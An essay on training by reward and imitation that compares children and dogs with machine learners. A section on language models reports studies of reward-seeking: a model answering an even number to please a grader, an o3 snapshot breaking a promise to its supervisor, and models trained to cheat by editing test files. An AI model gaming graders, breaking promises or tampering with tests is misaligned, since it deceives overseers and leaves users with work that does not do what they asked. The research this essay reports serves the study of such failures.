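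Participants had to teach a virtual dog to walk along a path to its house without entering the garden. The yard was a grid of nine tiles, and the correct route took four steps. In the first experiment, 39 people each saw 24 dogs take a single step and responded on a scale that ran from a mild shock through scolding and praise to a few treats. The researchers also asked them which combinations of scolding and praise a dog would find worthwhile. Judged by those answers, 36 of the 39 had given feedback that a dog could exploit by going in circles. With 80 new participants, it made no difference whether the scale offered only physical rewards and punishments or only words.

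People might notice the problem if they trained one dog over time. In two further experiments, the dog improved on a fixed schedule, regardless of how it was trained. Participants slowly reduced their rewards for intermediate steps but never stopped giving them. After seven days of perfect performance, the net reward for the longest loop was no longer significantly above zero.

The decisive experiments used learners that really responded. Each of three studies had 180 participants, who trained one of six algorithms for ten simulated days. Four of the algorithms maximised reward. The other two treated each reward as evidence about which policy, $\pi^*$, the teacher had in mind:

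$$P(\pi^* \mid \text{history}) \propto P(\pi^*)\prod_i P(f_i \mid s_i, a_i, \pi^*)$$

Here $f_i$ is the feedback for taking action $a_i$ in situation $s_i$. Suppose the learner is 50% confident that it should turn right rather than left, and expects praise nine times in ten for the correct turn and one time in ten for the wrong one. If it turns right and hears praise, its confidence in "right" rises to 90%, and after a second round of praise to nearly 99%. A third round would teach it almost nothing, so it has no reason to go back for more praise.

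In all three studies, participants taught every kind of learner to stay on the path. Only the learners that treated the rewards as messages consistently went on to the house, while the reward-maximising ones tended to walk up and down the path collecting praise. Participants saw this happen and supposedly had a bonus at stake, but they did not cut their rewards any faster for these learners. The result was much the same when the dog was replaced by a four-year-old boy who had to reach the bathroom without stepping on a white carpet.

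The experiments tested people as teachers of cartoon children and dogs, so they don't establish that a real child, let alone a real dog, takes praise as information. But Ho and colleagues cite research in which people took praise as a bad sign if they believed the teacher already knew their ability, which is hard to explain if praise is simply pleasant. Something similar may hold for punishment. Sarin, Ho and colleagues found in *Punishment* that people expect a punishment that imposes no loss on the offender to work as well as one that does, provided it communicates. Engineers who reward a program step by step may therefore be giving it feedback meant for someone who would interpret it as a message.

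### Language models and their graders

A language model is trained on a great deal of text about how developers train language models, so it can act on information about its grader as well as on the rewards themselves. Researchers call a model reward-seeking when it chooses its behaviour according to what it believes the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a short account by researchers at OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, describes a case in which a user asked a model for a random odd number. A stray block of data in the prompt indicated that a grader would reward even numbers, and the model answered 4.

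Usually the grader and the user want the same thing, and then nobody can tell from the answers which of them the model is following. The full paper, by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separates them by changing what the model believes. The researchers took two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. The other copy's documents reverse the two preferences. Both copies then solved the same programming problems. If $f$ is a style and $R$ is how often a copy uses it, the measure is

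$$R(\text{grader wants } f,\ \text{users don't}) - R(\text{users want } f,\ \text{grader doesn't})$$

A model that ignores both preferences scores zero, and one that always follows the grader's preference scores 100 percentage points. If the users' preference did not oppose the grader's, a model trained to please users might also score highly by treating the grader's preference as evidence of theirs. The documents described only what people and graders preferred, never how a model behaved, so the copies had no examples of behaviour to imitate.

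Højmark and colleagues applied this to four snapshots from the training of o3, a model OpenAI released in 2025. They came from a reinforcement learning run aimed at capabilities, without safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model's tendency to favour the grader grew during training, whether the alternative was users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. The gaps changed comparatively little when the grader was not involved. The growth was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks, but results were mixed on the other two.

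The method also worked for honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, and then found that it could not finish the job without it. The late snapshot broke the promise 87% of the time if its documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who wanted honesty. If they described a grader that rewarded honesty and leaders who wanted the task finished, it did so 9% of the time. For the early snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late snapshot already broke the promise close to 87% of the time before it read any documents, so the documents hadn't taught it to lie. It largely stopped after reading that the grader rewarded honesty.

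Another test used models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tasks by editing the test files. On short Python problems, the gap for one style of code averaged 33 points in the ordinary version of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, and 86 points in the version trained to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points. Redwood had independently judged that the cheating was less deeply ingrained in the Kimi model.

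The experiments did not test the o3 that the public used, which had further training. Højmark and colleagues worry that safety training may only teach such a model what graders want, but they did not test that. The trend comes from a single training run, mostly on short tasks. They also tested two released models without modifying them, and models can differ widely, since gpt-oss-120b scored 33 and Kimi K2.5 scored 2. Those scores are less reliable than the increases, because one set of invented documents may have been more convincing than another.

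The snapshots resemble Griffiths's daughter more than the circling bicycle, because they changed their behaviour after reading about a reward, without receiving one.

### Permission to cheat

If a model takes account of what its trainers want, the same reward may teach it different things depending on what they tell it. Training a model to exploit its grader can make it misbehave in unrelated situations. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues found that a model learned less of this wider misbehaviour from the same reward when they told it during training that exploiting the grader was permitted. Højmark and colleagues explain that such an instruction narrows the difference between what developers intend and what they reward. Similarly, a child whose father tells her that dumping the crumbs is part of the game learns to play a game rather than to fool him.

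Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, found a similar effect in an experiment that didn't use rewards. They trained a model on example programs that passed the supplied tests but failed on other inputs, and changed the instructions to ask for programs like these. The model picked up less of the cheating than it did under ordinary instructions, and kept most of the skills they wanted. Across their four settings, the instructions that had most strongly produced the bad behaviour before training worked best.

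*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that models trained with such instructions can still misbehave when the prompt contains certain cues, so a model may pass ordinary tests and behave badly elsewhere.

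## Experiments on imitation in children and machines

A teacher who can't find a safe reward can demonstrate the task instead. Christian regards imitation as a large part of how people raise children to behave as they do. In his interview with Wiblin and Harris, he said that babies can copy an adult's facial expression within about 45 minutes of birth, although they have never seen a mirror and must somehow match the look of another face to the feel of their own. He took this as evidence that the ability is "utterly hardwired".

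### Newborns and tongues

In *Imitation of Facial and Manual Gestures by Human Neonates* (1977), Meltzoff and Moore reported that infants 12 to 21 days old copied facial and hand gestures, months earlier than the psychologist Jean Piaget had thought possible. Their first experiment had six infants. Christian's figure presumably comes from their 1983 study of 40 newborns, aged 42 minutes to three days.

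Newborns often stick out their tongues unprompted, so a single matching gesture does not prove imitation. Researchers usually compare how often a baby does it while watching an adult do the same with how often the baby does it while watching something else, typically an adult opening her mouth. The result can depend on which comparison they choose.

Oostenbroek, Suddendorf and colleagues (2016), in *Comprehensive Longitudinal Study Challenges the Existence of Neonatal Imitation in Humans*, used ten comparisons for each gesture. They tested 106 infants at one, three, six and nine weeks of age, and 64 of them provided enough data to follow over the whole period. An experimenter made four faces, two hand gestures and three sounds, and also showed the infants a spoon poking out of a tube and a box opening. The infants did not produce any of the nine human gestures more often in response to the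 matching gesture than to all the others. Sticking out the tongue came closest, as infants did it more in response to a tongue than to the objects, hands or sounds, but not significantly more than to an open mouth, a happy face or a sad face. Using only the traditional comparison with an open mouth, the team would have found "imitation" at one and nine weeks, but using only the happy face, they would have found none at any age.

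Meltzoff, Murray and eleven other colleagues (2018) replied with a list of 11 flaws in *Re-examination of Oostenbroek et al. (2016)*. They objected that the infants saw each gesture for 30 seconds at most, that some were drowsy, and that no newborn can say "ee". They also reanalysed the data and found that, at every age, infants put out their tongues more in response to a tongue than to the average of all ten alternatives, by between 0.24 and 0.40 standard deviations. The difference is real, but it doesn't resolve the main doubt, which is whether babies just put out their tongues at expressive faces. Seven of the ten alternatives were objects, hands and sounds, so babies who did that would also score above the average. Oostenbroek and colleagues acknowledged some evidence against this explanation, since the faces making sounds were also moving but did not have this effect.

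Some evidence supported the complaint about timing. *Enactivism and neonatal imitation* reports that a review by Moshe Anisfeld found an effect in 12 of 23 tests of tongue protrusion but only 3 of 16 tests of mouth opening. All 11 tongue-protrusion tests that found no effect used demonstrations shorter than 40 seconds, and every demonstration longer than 60 seconds produced an effect.

Davis, Redshaw and colleagues, in *Does neonatal imitation exist?*, later pooled 336 results from 26 papers and could not confirm that timing matters. The average effect was fairly large, at 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.39 to 0.96), but results varied widely between studies. The researchers' institution explained this variation, while none of 13 differences in method that earlier reviewers had blamed did, including the length of the demonstration. Six of the sixteen groups consistently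 found imitation. Small studies with large positive effects had no counterparts with null or negative ones, as one would expect if disappointing results had gone unpublished. Either the laboratories that found imitation share some unwritten technique, or flexible choices in the analysis produced the effect. Several members of this team had also run the 2016 study, so neither side of the dispute is neutral.

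Newer studies have not settled whether newborns imitate. In *Positive evidence for neonatal imitation*, Nagy and colleagues found that babies up to three days old matched movements of the tongue, head and fingers. Simsir, Engur and Yılmaz tested 50 newborns, 23 of them slightly premature, and both groups stuck out their tongues more when they were shown someone doing the same. The only other gesture in their test was an open mouth, and that comparison had also produced an apparent effect in the 2016 data. In *Neonatal mimicry of caregivers at home*, parents made the faces while webcams filmed 17 babies. The tongue results were about three times as likely if the babies were not copying as if they were, and the mouth results were inconclusive.

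Newborns probably do put out their tongues more when they see an adult do it than when they watch most other things. It is still unclear whether this is imitation. The evidence for a general ability to copy expressions at birth is poor, so "utterly hardwired" is much too strong.

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes has long argued that people learn to imitate, and in *Imitation* (Heyes, 2016) she interpreted the 2016 results that way. An infant can't see its own smile, but it can see its mother smile back, and after enough of these exchanges it links the sight of a smile to the movement of smiling. LMU Munich's *Origin of cultural learning* describes a study that followed infants over time and concluded that they learn to imitate by being imitated.

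Richmond, Parrett and colleagues (2026), in *Two Weeks of Mirror Exposure Enhances Sensorimotor Cortex Activation*, tested the idea directly by giving some four-month-olds a toy with a mirror and others the same toy with the mirror covered. After two weeks, babies in the mirror group showed stronger responses to other babies' expressions in the brain areas that control movement. But their own facial muscles did not copy the expressions any more than before, so the results support at most half of the link that Heyes proposes. Most of the infants in the brain analysis also lacked usable recordings from before the training, so the researchers filled in averages. ManyBabies, a large study by many laboratories, is meant to repeat the original newborn experiments with standard methods.

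If Heyes is right, Christian's comparison still holds, but in a different form. Children would not be born able to imitate, and would need something like training before a demonstration could help them.

### The useless step

By the age of three, children copy very readily, and sometimes they copy steps that visibly do nothing towards the result. Psychologists call this "overimitation". Horner and Whiten (2005), in *Causal Knowledge and Imitation/Emulation Switching*, showed young chimpanzees and three- and four-year-old children how to get a reward out of a box with a stick. The demonstrator poked the stick into a hole in the top, then into an opening at the front, where the reward was. When the box was opaque, both species copied both steps. When it was transparent, they could see that a barrier stopped the stick below the top hole. The chimpanzees then mostly skipped the top hole, but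 the children still copied both steps.

Christian pointed out that five-year-olds copy the pointless actions even more than three-year-olds do, which makes the behavior hard to dismiss as immaturity. In his explanation, the children are reasoning about the demonstrator, while the chimpanzee thinks only about the box. The demonstrator is deliberately doing something that she knows the child can see is pointless, so the child concludes that she must have a reason.

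Lyons, Young and Keil (2007), in *The Hidden Structure of Overimitation*, thought the children were mistaken about how the box worked. They first taught three- to five-year-olds to spot silly steps with familiar objects, such as tapping a jar with a feather before opening it. The children still copied useless steps on unfamiliar puzzle boxes, even when they believed the experiment was over and even after the experimenter had told them to do only what they had to. Lyons and colleagues concluded that children automatically take an adult's deliberate action on a new object to be part of how the object works. Consistent with this, the children largely stopped copying the useless step when it involved a separate object with no physical connection to the one holding the prize.

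A third account is that children treat the useless step as a rule about how the task is done. Ben Kenward (2012), in *Over-imitating Preschoolers Believe Unnecessary Actions Are Normative*, had 48 three- and five-year-olds watch a demonstration together with a puppet. When the puppet left out the useless step, most of the children protested, even when it had already reached the goal. A child who believed the step was needed to open the box should have been surprised by the puppet's success, or changed her mind.

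Children's copying after an instruction not to is hard to explain if they copy to be sociable, and a misunderstanding of the mechanism doesn't easily explain why they protest at a puppet that has succeeded. Both explanations could be true, for different children or different tasks. Christian's version is harder to test because "there must be a reason" covers a hidden mechanism as well as a custom. He also told Wiblin and Harris that children can say which step is silly and copy it anyway. Children in the Lyons experiments had shown that they could identify silly steps with jars and feathers, but the two sides dispute whether they knew which steps were silly on the puzzle boxes.

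Wiblin raised one prediction of his account, that children should not copy an odd action if they can see another explanation for it. In *Rational Imitation in Preverbal Infants* (Gergely, Bekkering and Király, 2002), 14-month-olds watched an adult switch on a lamp with her forehead. Later, 69% of the infants used their own foreheads if her hands had been free, but only 21% did if she had been holding a blanket around herself, apparently because her hands were busy and theirs were not. Other researchers have since suggested that the blanket merely distracted the infants from what she did with her head.

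A program that learns by imitation also copies useless steps, but without needing a theory about the demonstrator. Christian gave the example of a company that trains a tool for screening job applications on its hiring decisions from the 1990s. By default, the tool will screen applicants as the company did then. Wiblin observed that copying one's elders works best in a world that stays the same, and Christian added that it also works badly in a world you want to change.

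### A car that copied its driver

In the early 1990s Dean Pomerleau, a student at Carnegie Mellon University, taught a neural network called ALVINN to steer by showing it how he turned the wheel. According to Christian, the network received images of the road measuring about 30 by 30 pixels and ran on a computer with a tenth of the processing power of the first Apple Watch. Early one Sunday, when the roads were nearly empty, it steered a military Hummer between Pittsburgh and Lake Erie for two hours without Pomerleau intervening. It did not control the accelerator or brakes, or change lanes.

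The weakness of this method is that the learner's own actions determine what it sees next. If the car steers slightly wrong on a bend, it ends up at an angle to the road. A competent driver never gets into that position, so the training data contain no example of how to recover, and the next action is likely to be worse.

A small calculation shows how bad this can get. Suppose a task has $T$ steps, and in the situations that the teacher encounters, the program chooses wrongly at an average rate of $\varepsilon$ per step. In the worst case all of its errors come at the first step, where the chance of one is then $\varepsilon T$, and it never recovers, so each error spoils all $T$ steps. The expected number of spoiled steps is

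$$\varepsilon T \times T = \varepsilon T^2$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 100$, one run in ten goes wrong at the start and loses 100 steps, so the average loss is 10 steps per run. If the errors are spread evenly over the run, the average is about 5, still far more than you would expect from an error rate of one in a thousand.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The program takes over some or all of the driving, and the teacher records what they would have done in each situation it gets into. The researchers add these corrections to the training data, retrain the program and repeat. Now $\varepsilon$ measures errors in the situations the program produces, so the expected number of errors in a run is $\varepsilon T$, or 0.1 in the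 example. In a racing game, a program trained by ordinary imitation kept falling off the track however much data it had, because each extra good lap showed it much the same situations. A program trained with DAgger stopped falling off after 15 rounds.

The two figures are not quite comparable, because an error rate of one in a thousand is harder to achieve when the test includes situations caused by the program's own mistakes. The better bound also assumes that a single mistake is easy to correct, which isn't true if a car goes over a cliff. Christian described a version of the method in which control passes at random between a human driver and the program. As the program improves, the driver eventually can't tell which of them is driving.

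It is sometimes easier to mount extra cameras pointing left and right, and teach the car to steer right whenever the road looks like the left-hand picture. A Swiss group used the same method to train a small drone to follow a path, using pictures from a hiker who wore three cameras on an Alpine trail. This only works if one knows in advance what a mistake will look like.

For more than a decade, the gap between $\varepsilon T^2$ and $\varepsilon T$ was the standard argument against pure copying. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that much of this gap can disappear. A longer demonstration contains more steps to learn from, so if the program uses the same rule at every step, its error rate should fall as demonstrations get longer. They proved that, under certain conditions, the number of demonstrations needed does not grow with the length of the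 task. Training must penalise the program by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the teacher's action, which is also how developers pretrain language models. The program must be able to represent the teacher's policy, the set of policies it chooses among must not be too complex, and the total reward at stake must not grow with the task. If each step instead carries its own reward, so that the total grows with the task, the loss grows in proportion to $T$, as it does with DAgger. For a teacher who always acts the same way in the same situation, corrections can't improve on this without further assumptions.

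Those are substantial conditions, particularly the one about representing the teacher. Developers frequently train small language models on large ones' answers, even though a small model often can't do everything that a large one does. The small model is then in ALVINN's position. Each fragment of text it writes becomes part of what it has to continue, and the large model's answers contain few of the mistakes that the small model makes.

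In *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), Kevin Lu and the AI company Thinking Machines Lab described a remedy close to DAgger. The small model writes its own answer, and a large model scores each fragment by how likely it would have been to write the same thing at that point. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) found that this gave a small model better results than reinforcement learning, in about a tenth of the computing time. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) used the same model as both teacher and student. The teacher was given a worked demonstration and corrected what the student wrote without one.

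### Copying an action and grasping its purpose

All these methods teach a learner what to do in a given situation without requiring it to know what the teacher is trying to achieve. Toddlers seem to work out a teacher's goal quite early.

In *Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees*, Warneken and Tomasello (2006) put 24 children aged 18 months in ten situations where an adult had a problem, such as a dropped clothes peg or a cupboard he couldn't open with his hands full. All but two helped at least once, usually within seconds and before he had asked. In a control condition where the adult threw the peg down on purpose, the children seldom brought it back, so they were not helping just because they liked handing things to people. Three young chimpanzees also fetched objects that a familiar person was reaching for, but did not help with the more complicated problems.

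Christian compares this with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that would explain observed behaviour. At Stanford, Pieter Abbeel, Andrew Ng and colleagues used it to teach a model helicopter to perform stunts. Their program estimated what expert pilots were attempting and then learned its own way of doing it, whereas ALVINN could only have learned which way the pilots moved the stick.

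The toddler and the program face the same problem. Engineers didn't get it from Warneken and Tomasello's experiment, since they had posed it by about 2000, several years earlier. The comparison tells us much less about how toddlers solve the problem. Behaviour never determines a reward uniquely. If every outcome is worth zero, any behaviour is optimal, and potential-based shaping doesn't change the best policy, so an observer who sees only that policy can't detect it. A program therefore needs its designer to supply assumptions about which rewards are plausible, while a toddler can draw on a year and a half of living among people who drop things and want them back.

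Christian's essay also describes the toddlers' ability as "more or less hardwired". Its early appearance is some evidence for that, and he notes that children can infer what someone wants years before they pass tests of understanding false beliefs. But children can learn a good deal in 18 months, and the dispute about newborns is another reason for caution. He is more careful about machines. He notes that a robot that sees you reach for a coffee cup must conclude that you should have the coffee, not that it should want coffee itself. He also points out that looking after someone often means not letting them do what they are trying to do, and it isn't obvious what reward to infer from that.

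In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Anthropic tested more directly whether it helps to teach a language model the reasons for good behaviour, using older versions of the company's model, Claude. Training a model on cases resembling a test of misbehaviour improved its results on that test but not on separate audits. Training it instead to advise people facing ethical dilemmas almost entirely stopped it from misbehaving in a test where the model itself faced fictional dilemmas, even though giving advice is a rather different task. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic sets out how the model should act and why, also helped, as did training on stories about AI systems that behave well.

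The results are consistent with the first model having copied the answers and the second having understood the point. But the second may also have done better because explanations and stories cover more varied situations than near-copies of one test, and variety alone often helps a model to generalise. The improvement also doesn't always carry over to new situations. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside the models, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.
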